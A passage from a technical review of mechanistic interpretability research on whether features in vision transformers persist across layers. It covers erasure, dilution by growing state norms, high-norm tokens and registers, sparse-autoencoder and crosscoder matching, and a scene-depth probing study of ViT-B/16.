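Suppose a state x consists of a vector f, which stores one feature, and a remainder u at right angles to it. If f holds 5% of the squared length of x and a later block deletes it, the state becomes u. The cosine between the two states is

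cos(x, u) = ‖u‖ / ‖x‖ = √0.95 = 0.975

By this measure the state has hardly changed, but the feature stored in f is gone. The deletion would not stand out in the norm ratio either. To delete f, a sublayer has to write −f, which is 0.22 times as long as the state. The norm ratio is then about 4.5, so the skip connection still seems to carry nearly everything.

A single feature may account for less than 5% of a state's squared length. If the squared length of a ViT-B/16 state were spread evenly over its 768 dimensions, each direction would hold 0.13% of it, and deleting one would leave a cosine similarity of 0.9993 with the original state.

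CKA can be less sensitive still. Suppose features lie along separate axes at right angles and vary independently across images, with variances v₁, v₂ and so on. If a block deletes feature j, the CKA between the layers before and after is

CKA = √(1 − vⱼ² / Σ vᵢ²)

With 20 features of equal variance, deleting one gives a CKA of 0.975, the same as the cosine in the first example. If one feature accounts for half of the variance and ten others for 5% each, deleting one of the ten gives 0.995. Because CKA squares the variances, a few high-variance features can mostly determine the score and hide changes in the rest.

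Conversely, similarity can be low even when a feature is still present. If later blocks add a vector of length 30 at right angles to a state of length 10, the cosine between the new state and the earlier one is only 0.32, although the sum still contains all of the earlier state. Jacobs and colleagues found that state lengths grow from layer to layer in DINOv2. The near right angles that Jiang and colleagues measured between distant layers could therefore come from later blocks adding new vectors to the old ones, erasing the old ones, or both.

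## How later blocks overwrite, dilute or correct what earlier ones wrote

Suppose the MLP of block 2 writes a vector v into a patch token, and by block 9 v has little influence on what the sublayers compute. A later sublayer may have written −v, or the rest of the state may have grown so much that v is now a small part of it. The model may also have stopped using the token to represent its own patch. If a researcher added v instead, later blocks may also have pushed the disturbed state back towards its usual path.

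Similarity scores for whole states can't separate these cases, but each of them leaves a different trace in the residual stream.

### Erasure

Janiak and colleagues found their example of erasure in GELU-4L, a small language model that represents each token with 512 numbers. Later attention heads read the output of L0H2, a head in the first block, and wrote its negative.

They ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data and used the projection ratio to track each component's output. Six of the eight heads in the third block wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Together they removed 90.7% of that output in the median case. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, where a value above 100% means that the heads wrote more than was needed to cancel it.

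The removal depended on L0H2's output, so the six heads were not writing in the opposite direction to the earlier vector for unrelated reasons. When they could no longer read that output, each head's own share of the removal fell to nearly zero. The projection ratio still declined after the third block in that test, which suggests that later sublayers also remove some of the vector.

Three results together therefore identify erasure: the projection ratio drops at a particular sublayer, that sublayer's output has a negative component along v, and the drop mostly disappears when the sublayer can no longer read v.

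Researchers who overlook erasure can credit a component with an effect it doesn't have. A common method, direct logit attribution, applies the model's output layer directly to the vector one component wrote, as if that vector reached the end intact. By this method, the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution to the prediction. In one prompt, about an object on the top or bottom of a cupboard, L0H2 seemed to favour the word "bottom", even after Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text.

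That result also limits what the example shows about features. If L0H2 writes much the same thing regardless of the text, part of its output is constant, and cancelling that part removes no information about the input. The test with unrelated text covered only the directions of four words, so the rest of the output may well vary. The experiment is still much better evidence that transformers cancel earlier vectors than that they delete features.

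*Through the Looking Glass* reports heavy losses of early vectors in a language model with 12 blocks and 768 numbers per token, the same dimensions as ViT-B/16. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one written in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. The bottom two layers largely erased the vector that identifies the input word but stored the word's identity along other directions, so the information survived, as in the toy network that rotates its states.

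A linear function is enough for such removal, because it can subtract the same fraction of a vector whatever the vector's length. According to *Through the Looking Glass*, three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the state it receives.

A brief literature search found no equivalent experiment in a ViT. Such an experiment would track the output of one head or MLP through the later sublayers, identify the components whose outputs oppose it, and then stop those components from reading it.

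### Dilution

A vector can also lose influence while it stays in the stream unchanged, because LayerNorm shrinks it as the rest of the state grows. Before the learned scale and shift, every normalised state in ViT-B/16 has the same length, √768 = 27.7. If v and the state x both have a mean of zero, the part of the sublayer's input that comes from v has length

27.7 × ‖v‖ / ‖x‖

For a vector of length 2, this is 5.5 when the state has length 10, 2.8 at length 20 and 1.4 at length 40.

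The growth in state length that Jacobs and colleagues found in DINOv2 occurs in patch tokens, register tokens and the class token. Any additive network should show some growth. If 24 sublayers each write a vector of the same length, all at right angles to one another, their sum is √24 ≈ 4.9 times as long as each one. The first vector is then only about 20% as long as the sum, although no sublayer has erased any of it.

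A projection ratio that stays at 1 while ‖v‖ / ‖x‖ falls indicates dilution. A probe from an earlier block then gives the same readings on the raw stream but weaker ones on normalised states.

Weaker readings are not necessarily less accurate. Suppose a later sublayer reads a feature with weights w, and the state consists of v and a remainder u. Its reading is

(w · v + w · u) / σ

where σ is the state's standard deviation. Doubling σ halves the signal from v and the interference from u by the same factor, so weights twice as large would restore the original reading. Accuracy suffers only if the vectors that made the state longer also have a component along w.

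Other parts of a sublayer are more sensitive. Each hidden unit of an MLP adds a learned constant to its weighted sum that doesn't shrink with the signal, so a unit that v used to activate may stay inactive. An attention score is the product of a query from one token and a key from another. If both tokens' states double in length, the part of the score that depends on v in both of them falls to a quarter. Training can adjust the weights to typical growth, but all tokens share the same weights, and some tokens' states grow far more than others.

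*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a related limitation. Features from much earlier layers remain in the sum, but a later sublayer cannot pick out the output of one particular layer. The paper's design, which extends one from 2025, keeps the embedding and every sublayer's output as separate sources (25 in a network of 12 blocks). Each sublayer reads its own weighted mixture of these sources. In principle, a late sublayer could give most of the weight to an early output, however much other sublayers had written since.

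### Replacement of local content in a few patch tokens

In some ViTs, a small number of patch tokens develop a much larger norm, or vector length, than the rest. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined these tokens in the largest DINOv2 model in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. Most patch tokens at the model's output had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150 and were roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

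The long tokens mostly belonged to patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, such as pieces of plain background. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the model recognises these patches as redundant and reuses their tokens to hold information about the whole image. They tested the idea with linear probes:

- Position: a probe named the correct grid position for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm tokens. Its average error was 0.79 grid positions for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones.
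- Pixels: the error in reconstructing the patch's own pixels was 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones.
- Image class: a probe given one ordinary token classified 65.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 69.0% for one high-norm token. The gap was far larger for fine distinctions. For models of aircraft, accuracy was 17.1% with an ordinary token and 79.1% with a high-norm one.

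This combination of worse local readings and better global ones indicates replacement. The pixel result is especially strong evidence because a patch of plain background should be easier to reconstruct than a detailed one.

However, the local results do not show that the information is gone. Darcet and colleagues seem to have trained one probe for position and one for pixels, and scored both kinds of token with them. Only about 2% of tokens are high-norm, so such a probe mainly learns how ordinary tokens encode these properties. It could fail on high-norm tokens because the information is missing or because they encode it differently. A probe trained only on high-norm tokens would better test whether the information persists.

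#### How the long tokens arise

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the source of the long tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model trained to match images with captions. They recorded the largest patch norm after each attention and MLP sublayer for 1,000 images. This norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6 (in the paper's numbering). Fewer than ten of that MLP's hidden units were consistently very active on the long tokens and seemed to produce them.

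To test this, the researchers located the units in the early layers most responsible for the high norms. They copied each unit's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, while changing randomly selected units had little effect. They could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

The MLP cannot have supplied the information about the rest of the image because, as Murphy notes, only attention exchanges information between patches. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues showed the separate roles of attention and the MLP more clearly by adding an extra token that started as a vector of zeros and moving the high activations there. In a larger DINOv2 model, a probe on this token classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, the same as a probe on an original high-norm token and well above the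 73.3% for a probe on a central patch. The extra token had no patch of its own, so all its information about the image came through attention.

The model also uses the long tokens. Setting the units that produce them to zero reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet performance by about 20%, but moving those units' activations to the extra token left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%.

It is less clear what happens to a token's local content when the token becomes ten times as long. If nothing cancels the earlier vectors, LayerNorm reduces them to about a tenth of their former strength. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found that making a token long weakens the influence of its patch. When they moved the high activations onto misleading words placed in images, the model's robustness to this kind of attack improved by 43%. Dilution alone could explain this result, but so could erasure. The projection ratio of the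 local vectors would distinguish the two, but neither study of the long tokens reports it.

Training ViTs with extra tokens, called registers, also solves the problem. When Darcet and colleagues did this, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In DINOv2, a linear probe's error in estimating scene depth fell from 0.378 to 0.366, and its segmentation score rose from 46.6 to 47.9. In a ViT trained with class labels, the depth error hardly changed. The modest gains are consistent with the small number of patches affected.

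#### Which architectures do this

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the probing on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). The table gives results for ordinary tokens first, then high-norm tokens. Swin-S and PVT-b2 are hierarchical ViTs, which reduce the grid of patches in stages instead of keeping one token per patch throughout.

| Model | Correct position | Pixel error | Correct image class |
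|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (largest) | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DINOv2-S (small) | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The pixel and class results support replacement in the three plain ViTs with distinct high-norm tokens (DINOv2-G, DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B). The evidence on position is weaker. In OpenCLIP-B, predictions of exact position were right slightly more often for high-norm tokens than for ordinary ones, but their average error was larger (6.38 grid positions against 3.87). In DeiT3-M, the accuracies were almost equal. Only DINOv2-G, whose ordinary tokens encode position well, shows a clear loss of position information.

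Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the 2% with the largest norms in each model, so DINOv2-S is included even though it has no real outliers. Its high-norm tokens still did worse on position and pixels, so a moderate gap on these local measures isn't enough to show that a token's local information has been replaced.

The pattern doesn't hold in the hierarchical models. In Swin-S the longest tokens were better for reconstructing pixels, and in PVT-b2 they were worse for identifying the image's class. PVT-b2's perfect score on position may only mean that its long tokens always occur in the same few places.

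Model size also does not reliably predict whether a ViT will have high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in several small models, including OpenCLIP-B, but not in the base-sized DINOv2. Researchers who study a feature in a ViT therefore have to check the norms of its patch tokens. If the feature is scene depth, patches showing plain walls and skies are the most likely to be affected.

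### Self-correction after a disturbance

Later blocks may also counteract a change that a researcher makes. Jacobs and colleagues tested this in the largest DINOv2 with four register tokens, using images from ImageNet's validation set. The procedure had three steps:

1. At a chosen layer, add a small random vector εu to the state. The numbers in u come from a standard normal distribution, and ε sets the size of the disturbance.
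2. Run the remaining blocks and divide each later state by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. At the last layer, compute 1 minus the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed states. Dividing by ε gives the sensitivity to a disturbance at that layer.

On average, the disturbed path bent back towards the undisturbed one. Jacobs and colleagues took this as evidence that the blocks correct small errors.

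Dilution would produce some of the same bending. Suppose a disturbance of length 1, at right angles to a state of length 10, turns the state by 5.7 degrees. If later blocks write what they would have written without the disturbance, and the state grows to length 40 while staying at right angles to it, the angle shrinks to 1.4 degrees. The path seems to return even though no block has responded to the disturbance.

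Comparing disturbances at different layers can help show whether later blocks correct errors. If the blocks didn't respond to a disturbance, one of fixed size would reach the last layer unchanged wherever it started, and the sensitivity would be the same for all layers. If each block corrected part of the error, a disturbance at an early layer would be smaller by the last layer than one at a late layer.

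The paper describes this result for patch tokens in two incompatible ways. Read literally, the figure's caption says that sensitivity falls as the number of remaining layers grows, which is the pattern expected from correction. The main text says that sensitivity falls as the disturbance moves to later layers, which would mean that early disturbances leave a larger trace and would suggest that later blocks amplify them. The evidence that patch tokens correct themselves is therefore weaker than the bending path suggests.

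According to both the caption and the text, late disturbances have a larger effect than early ones for the class token. Jacobs and colleagues attribute this to the class token collecting information from the whole image near the end of the network. The difference could mean that later blocks remove part of an early disturbance, or that the last blocks amplify a late one.

They also scaled each layer's average state to length 1 and fitted a linear map from each layer's average to the next layer's, separately for each type of token. The maps shrank patch-token components the most and class-token components the least, with register tokens in between. This is consistent with patch tokens returning to a common path. But the scaling limits how much growth the fit can find, and the maps describe how averages change in undisturbed runs, not how the model reacts to an error.

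A direct test would subtract the undisturbed state from the disturbed one at every later layer and compute the projection ratio of the difference onto the original disturbance. A ratio of 1 would mean that the disturbance remains in full and only dilution has reduced the angle. A lower ratio would mean that later blocks had written in the opposite direction.

Random noise also differs from a change to a feature because it spreads over all the dimensions of the stream, so very little of it lies along any one direction that the blocks use. The fading of Sanghavi's scene-depth patches may therefore involve a different response from the one Jacobs and colleagues measured.

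### Attention or MLP

The two sublayers have different parts in these mechanisms, and for some of them nobody has separated the contributions.

| Mechanism | Projection ratio of the earlier vector | Sublayer responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Falls towards 0 | Attention in GELU-4L; unknown in ViTs |
| Dilution | Stays at 1 | Either, since any write can lengthen the state |
| Replacement of local content | Not measured | An MLP lengthens the token; attention brings in global information |
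| Self-correction | Not measured | Not separated |

GELU-4L is weak evidence about which sublayer would erase a local feature in a ViT. Because an attention head outputs an average over tokens, it can precisely cancel a vector in one patch token only if it attends mostly to that token or to others that hold the same vector. A head can easily cancel a vector that is the same in every token, but scene depth differs from patch to patch. An MLP uses only the token's own state, which already contains the vector to be cancelled, so MLPs seem more likely than attention heads to erase local features.

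To test whether later MLPs or attention overwrite a feature, researchers could change a patch token's state at an early layer and hold the later MLP outputs at their original values while letting the attention outputs change. They could then repeat the run with the attention outputs held fixed instead. If the change persists only when the MLP outputs are fixed, the MLPs were overwriting it.

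## Which individual features survive from layer to layer

A probe can follow scene depth through a ViT because researchers have measured distances to train it on. Most of what a ViT represents has no such labels. To find features that nobody has named in advance, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A common version computes

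z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix W gives every feature in the dictionary a score for the state x. TopK keeps the k highest scores, called activations, and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction. If only "green" and "round" are active, with activations of 3 and 2, the rebuilt state x̂ is 3 times the green direction plus 2 times the round direction plus the constant b. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible, and the remaining difference between them is the error term.

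An SAE trained on layer 3 says nothing about layer 4. Researchers have several ways of linking features across layers, and each makes its own assumption about what a persisting feature looks like:

- Matched SAEs: each layer has its own dictionary, and researchers pair features whose directions have a high cosine similarity. A persisting feature has to keep roughly the same direction and have a single counterpart in the next dictionary.
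- Causal edges: researchers estimate how much a feature at one layer affects a feature at the next. The direction may change, but an edge can also join two different features, such as "round" and "apple".
- Multi-layer SAE: one dictionary serves the states of every layer. A persisting feature has to keep the same direction throughout.
- Crosscoder: each feature has one activation for all layers but a separate direction at each layer. The direction may turn freely. However, a crosscoder cannot express that block 9 erased "green" in one image and kept it in another, because both layers share the activation.
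- Cross-layer transcoder: features computed from the input of one MLP help to predict the output of that MLP and, as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes, of all later ones. A vector that stays in the residual stream without changing what any MLP writes leaves no trace in these predictions.

### The features of three ViTs

The broadest evidence on ViTs comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). The researchers trained SAEs on layers 0 to 10 of three base-sized models: a ViT-B/16 trained on class labels, the image model of CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DINOv2. They examined 200 features per layer in each model, 6,600 in total. They assigned each feature to a category, such as colour, line, texture or object, by looking at the patches and images that activated it most.

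They also rated how easy features and individual neurons were to interpret, without knowing which was which, and 16 students from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the SAE features easier to interpret at every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with abstract features such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

Features for colours and lines were common in the early layers, and features for objects and their parts were common in the later ones. The early features are very local. One feature at layer 0 responds to an L-shaped corner inside a single patch but not to the same corner split across several patches. At layer 5, another responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Other features detect curves or positions in the image.

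This shift could occur even if later blocks do not erase colour. The SAEs normalise each state and keep only the k highest scores, so dilution alone could make colour features rarer in the later dictionaries.

### Tracing causal edges

To connect the features, the researchers estimated the importance of an edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

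Here u and d are the features' activations, u′ is the median of u over the dataset, and m is the score for the image's class minus the average score over all classes. Suppose "green" has an activation of 4 at one layer and a median of 0. If each unit of "green" adds 0.5 to "apple" at the next layer, and each unit of "apple" adds 0.3 to m, the edge from "green" to "apple" has an importance of 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6.

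The formula assumes that effects stay proportional as an activation changes. Gradients in ViTs are noisy, so the researchers used a method that removes or rescales some of the paths that gradients flow through. They also combined the effects over all tokens. This cut the calculation to a few seconds per image, but it means that an edge from "green" at layer 2 to "green" at layer 3 does not show whether the colour stayed in its own token or attention copied it from another. The edge also combines the skip connections with both sublayers, so it does not show whether the feature was passively carried forward or recomputed.

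A circuit is the set of features that matter most for one prediction. The researchers built each circuit backwards, starting with the most important features at the last layer, then adding the features at the layer before with the strongest edges to those, and so on. They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. The table gives the scores in per cent, with scores for randomly chosen features in brackets.

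| Test | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score kept with only the circuit | 94.1 (30.2) | 85.1 (27.5) | 82.3 (27.0) |
| Class score lost without the circuit | 99.6 (78.1) | 99.8 (90.1) | 99.7 (84.4) |
| Fall in later features after removing earlier ones | 54.5 (35.6) | 54.8 (33.9) | 53.8 (31.1) |

The second test separates good circuits from random ones poorly, since removing random features also destroys most of the class score. The third test is the most relevant to persistence. When the researchers set a circuit's features at one layer to their median values, the circuit's features at later layers lost a little over half of their activation. Later features therefore depend on earlier ones, but the test does not show whether they continue the earlier features or combine them into new ones. All three scores summarise circuits of many sizes, up to entire dictionaries,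 so they do not show how much of a prediction a circuit with three features per layer explains.

### From green to Granny Smith

The paper's main example is a circuit of this small kind. It traces how the supervised ViT-B/16 recognises one photograph of a Granny Smith, a green apple:

1. In layers 0 to 5, the circuit consists mainly of features for the colour green.
2. At layer 6, features for round shapes appear. By layer 8 they have become more specific and respond to round fruit.
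3. At layer 9, a feature appears that responds only to Granny Smiths. It is still there at layer 10, where it contributes most to the prediction.

The green features are better evidence of persistence than the apple feature because they span six layers. The circuit follows the apple feature for only one step, because the "final layer" it lasts to is layer 10, the last layer with an SAE.

In an appendix, the researchers checked whether the circuit's features also keep their directions. For each feature, they found the feature at the next layer with the most similar direction, and that next-layer feature was always part of the circuit. In seven of the ten steps between layers, the strongest edges joined the features with the most similar directions. They concluded that the skip connections preserve these features.

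The exceptions were the steps from layer 0 to 1, from 3 to 4 and from 8 to 9. In the step from layer 3 to 4, two layer 3 features had similarly strong edges to the same layer 4 feature. Their cosines with it were 0.44 and 0.48, and their combined vector had a cosine of 0.62. The researchers took this to mean that the two earlier features jointly form the later one. The combined cosine adds little evidence for this, because any two directions at right angles with those individual cosines would have a combined cosine of 0.65. The single layer 3 feature most similar to the layer 4 feature had a cosine of 0.68 with it.

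The error term, the part of a layer's state that the SAE fails to capture, seemed to play a large part from layer 0 to 1 and from layer 8 to 9. This matters most for the apple feature, which appears at layer 9 and is produced partly by the layer-8 error term. The researchers accepted SAEs whose error term held up to 15% of a state's squared length, which is enough to contain many features.

A feature's direction can be similar at neighbouring layers and still turn a lot between layers 0 and 5, because small turns can add up. The directions could also be similar if a block deleted the green vector and wrote it again, as in the second toy network.

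Other circuits in the paper suggest that some intermediate features last for several layers. In a photograph of a tabby cat, features for whiskers appear at layers 2 through 5 and again at layer 8, where they help activate a cat's-face feature at layer 9. In DINOv2, the circuits for a hare and a goose share three features for the animal's eye, one at each of layers 3, 4 and 5.

The late features also affect the output. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and a graffiti feature at layer 9 contributes to the model's "freight car" prediction. The researchers removed this feature and six similar ones for other classes. The model got better at telling images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue (the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The remaining layers evidently did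 not fully restore what the researchers had removed.

### What early features contribute to later MLPs

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. They predicted the output of the MLP at layer j as

ŷⱼ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cⱼ

where cᵢ is the combined contribution of the features from layer i. Its share of the prediction is (cᵢ · ŷⱼ) / (ŷⱼ · ŷⱼ), the same calculation as the projection ratio. The shares add up to 1, and a negative share means that a layer's contribution opposes the total.

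In patch tokens, most of the prediction came from the MLP's own layer, with a little from its neighbours. In the class token, contributions were spread over many layers. The earliest layer still contributed noticeably to the prediction in patch tokens at every later layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues wrote that this "may indicate" that edges and textures persist instead of being fully overwritten.

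That share may have another explanation. The formula has no constant term, so the features have to supply each MLP's average output as well as its response to the particular image. Early features that are active for almost every patch could supply the average without carrying any information about edges. Subtracting the average output before computing the shares would test this.

Earlier features could persist perfectly even though each MLP's own layer dominates on the patch tokens. Suppose block 1 writes "green" and the vector stays in the stream unchanged. The MLP input at layer 9 then also contains "green", so the transcoder can predict the MLP's output from the layer-9 features alone.

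On average, the transcoders explained about 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with the largest errors in the middle layers. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all the MLP outputs for the class token in ViT-B/32 with transcoder outputs, accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet stayed at about 80%. Replacing them for every token reduced accuracy from 80.4% to 68.9%, but replacing only the last five MLPs caused no such drop. Errors in the patch tokens evidently accumulate across layers, and later blocks do not correct all of them. Because the transcoders leave out attention, they also cannot show whether a feature reached a later layer from another patch.

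### Crosscoders and the layers they rely on

A crosscoder seems better suited to the question because it describes the whole residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a way to separate features that persist unchanged from those that later computation modifies. A brief literature search found crosscoders trained across the layers of language models, but none trained on a ViT.

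The usual measure of a crosscoder feature's span is the length of its direction at each layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) compared this with a test of which layers the feature's activation depends on. They removed one layer's state from the crosscoder's input at a time and recorded the relative change in the activation, S. They then computed

coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / (largest S)

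With eight layers, coherence ranges from 1 (one layer determines the activation) to 8 (all layers matter equally). If removing each layer separately changed the activation by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the coherence would be 1.6 / 0.8 = 2.

In a language model with 410 million parameters, a feature's activation depended on about two layers on average. The same formula applied to the lengths of the directions gave more than 7, which made the features seem to span nearly all the layers. Demou and colleagues consider this a failure of standard crosscoders. They roughly doubled the coherence by linking the weights of different layers and hiding random layers during training. The most coherent features then responded to concepts such as US states, and the least coherent to surface patterns such as digits.

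Neither measure shows how many layers a feature lasts. If "green" persists unchanged through eight layers, the crosscoder needs to read only one of them to compute its activation at all eight, and the coherence can be 1. Hiding layers during training encourages the crosscoder to read several layers, but it doesn't change the network being described.

### How long features stay active

Two studies of language models come closer to measuring how long features last, and they seem to disagree. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the states of all layers in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay active, because the residual stream carries vectors forward. Instead, for a given token, most features were active at only one layer, though that layer could differ between tokens.

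The variance of the layer number, weighted by a feature's activation at each layer, measures how widely the feature is spread across layers. A feature active only at layer 4 has a variance of 0, while one equally active at layers 4 and 6 has a variance of 1. For a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the variance for the same feature over all tokens. In larger models, features were active at more layers.

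Changes in a feature's direction between layers do not seem to be the main reason features appear to switch off. Lawson and colleagues repeated the analysis after applying the trained maps of Belrose and colleagues, which bring the states of different layers into a more similar basis, and got broadly the same results. But their SAE normalises each state and keeps only the 32 highest activations, so dilution could make a feature seem to switch off.

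Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, found that features persisted over longer spans in Gemma 2, a language model with 26 layers. They trained separate SAEs on the layers, rescaled each feature to account for the growth in state length, and paired the features one to one to minimize the total squared distance between their weights. Another language model judged whether descriptions of the paired features meant the same thing. For features starting in layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers.

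The five-layer span describes how many layers in a row have a dictionary entry for a feature, while the multi-layer SAE shows how many layers a feature stays active for in a particular token. A dictionary can have an entry for "green" at five layers in a row even if no single token activates all five. The multi-layer SAE's measurement is therefore the relevant one for scene depth in one patch of one photograph.

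### When a match fails

The main objection to all matching is that separately trained dictionaries can divide the same state into different features. Suppose a token has the state (4, 3) at both layer 3 and layer 4, where the first coordinate is greenness and the second is roundness. The layer-3 SAE has the directions (1, 0) for "green" and (0, 1) for "round", with activations of 4 and 3. The layer-4 SAE has a single direction for green, round things, (0.8, 0.6), with an activation of 5.

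Both SAEs rebuild the state perfectly, but the new direction has a cosine of 0.8 with "green" and 0.6 with "round". If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.9, two features seem to disappear at layer 4 and a third seems to appear, although the state has not changed.

Mismatches of this kind are common even within one layer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of SAEs that had the same number of features but allowed different numbers to be active at once. When a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 76% of the features matched in dictionaries of 512, 72% in dictionaries of 4,096 and 50% in dictionaries of 32,768. A 50% match rate between two layers could therefore mean that half of the features changed or that none did.

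Balagansky and colleagues had the same problem in the first layers of Gemma 2, where they found almost no feature pairs with the same meaning. They blamed this mainly on the SAEs, whose average number of active features varied between 59 and 141 over the first five layers. Choosing SAEs with more similar numbers improved the predictions of one layer's state from the previous layer's features. But this explains only part of the failure, because pairs with the same meaning stay rare until about layer 10, even though the numbers are steady at around 70 to 80 from layer 5 onwards. Real changes in the features, or early features that mix several meanings, may account for the rest.

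The same doubt applies to the Granny Smith circuit. In the written descriptions of the supervised ViT's circuits, the highest feature number in layers 0 to 5 is 1,438, but layer 6 has a feature numbered 2,676, which suggests that the layer-6 dictionary is larger. The round-shape features appear at the same layer, and a larger dictionary has more room for a separate "round" entry. Similarly, the apple feature at layer 9 could be a new name for a combination of colour and shape already present at layer 8.

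Running the layer-9 SAE on the layer-8 states would help settle whether the apple feature first arises at layer 9. If the feature is already active in those states, it arose earlier. In the toy example, running the layer-4 SAE on the layer-3 state gives an activation of 5, which shows that nothing changed between the two layers.

When a feature seems to disappear, researchers could train a new probe to predict its earlier activation from the later state. They could also match features by when they are active instead of by direction. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses this approach to follow features during a language model's training.

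## The scene-depth patching experiment in ViT-B/16

The claim that middle-layer directions are stable comes from a single-author preprint by Sanghavi, published in April 2026. He studied one model, a ViT-B/16 trained to classify images into about 21,000 classes. Its training included no information about distance. He trained probes for scene depth on every layer, removed the directions those probes read, and then patched the same directions between pairs of photographs.

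The patch effects differ greatly between early and middle layers. We would need to know what the effects would be without overwriting to tell whether they show that later blocks overwrite the early directions.

### Probes for scene depth

The distances came from NYU Depth V2, a set of indoor photographs with a measured distance for each pixel. Sanghavi averaged the distances within each of an image's 196 patches and divided each average by 10 metres, roughly the largest distance in the dataset. He used 675 photographs to train the probes, 120 to decide when to stop training and 654 to test them.

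At each of the 13 layers, he trained a linear probe to predict scene depth from the patch tokens, excluding the class token. As a control, he did the same on a copy of the network with random weights. Probes on the random network can still predict depth to some extent, because the bottom of an indoor photograph tends to show closer surfaces than the top, and the position vectors encode where each patch is. Only the improvement over this control is due to what the ViT learned.

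The table gives the mean error of the linear probes on the test photographs, converted to metres. The last two columns show the error after Sanghavi removed a direction from the trained ViT's states.

| Layer | Trained ViT | Random weights | Probe's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.127 | 1.195 | 2.850 | 1.228 |
| 3 | 1.076 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.887 | 1.112 | – | – |
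| 5 | 0.875 | 1.111 | 2.291 | 0.874 |
| 6 | 0.878 | 1.094 | 1.305 | 0.892 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.122 | 1.601 | 0.874 |
| 12 | 0.992 | 1.091 | 2.331 | 0.992 |

Most of the improvement comes from block 4. The error falls from 1.076 metres at layer 3 to 0.887 at layer 4, then hardly changes up to layer 8. Before block 4, the trained ViT is little better than a random one, whose lowest error at any layer is about 1.07 metres. The paper's tables don't give the error at layer 1, where Sanghavi made his earliest reported patch, but the errors at layers 0 and 3 suggest that the probe at layer 1 picks up very little of what the ViT has learned about distance.

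Sanghavi puts the peak for scene depth at layer 8. He also trained probes to detect whether an object boundary crosses a patch, and these did best at layer 5. He calls the gap of two to three layers between the peaks his central finding. However, the scene-depth error is 0.0875 at both layers, on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. On these figures, scene depth becomes readable about as early as boundaries do.

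He also writes that both signals collapse at layer 12, but only the boundary probes fall almost to the level of the random network. The scene-depth error rises by just 13% and stays below the random network's, so some learned information about distance remains.

Larger probes did no better than the linear probe. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units had a lowest error of 0.920 metres, which Sanghavi took as evidence that the ViT encodes scene depth linearly. But an MLP of this size can closely approximate a linear probe, so its worse result mainly shows that it overfitted the training photographs, as he notes. The ViT could still encode some depth information non-linearly.

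*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison on the same dataset for three larger ViTs trained without class labels. MLP probes did slightly better than linear ones on all three. In DINOv2, the share of predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance rose from 91.6% with a linear probe to 93.3% with an MLP. Most, but not all, of the readable information was linear in these models too.

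### Removing the direction a probe reads

To test whether scene depth lies along one direction, Sanghavi removed the probe's direction from every state. For a state h and a probe with weights w, the direction is u = w / ‖w‖ and the new state is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

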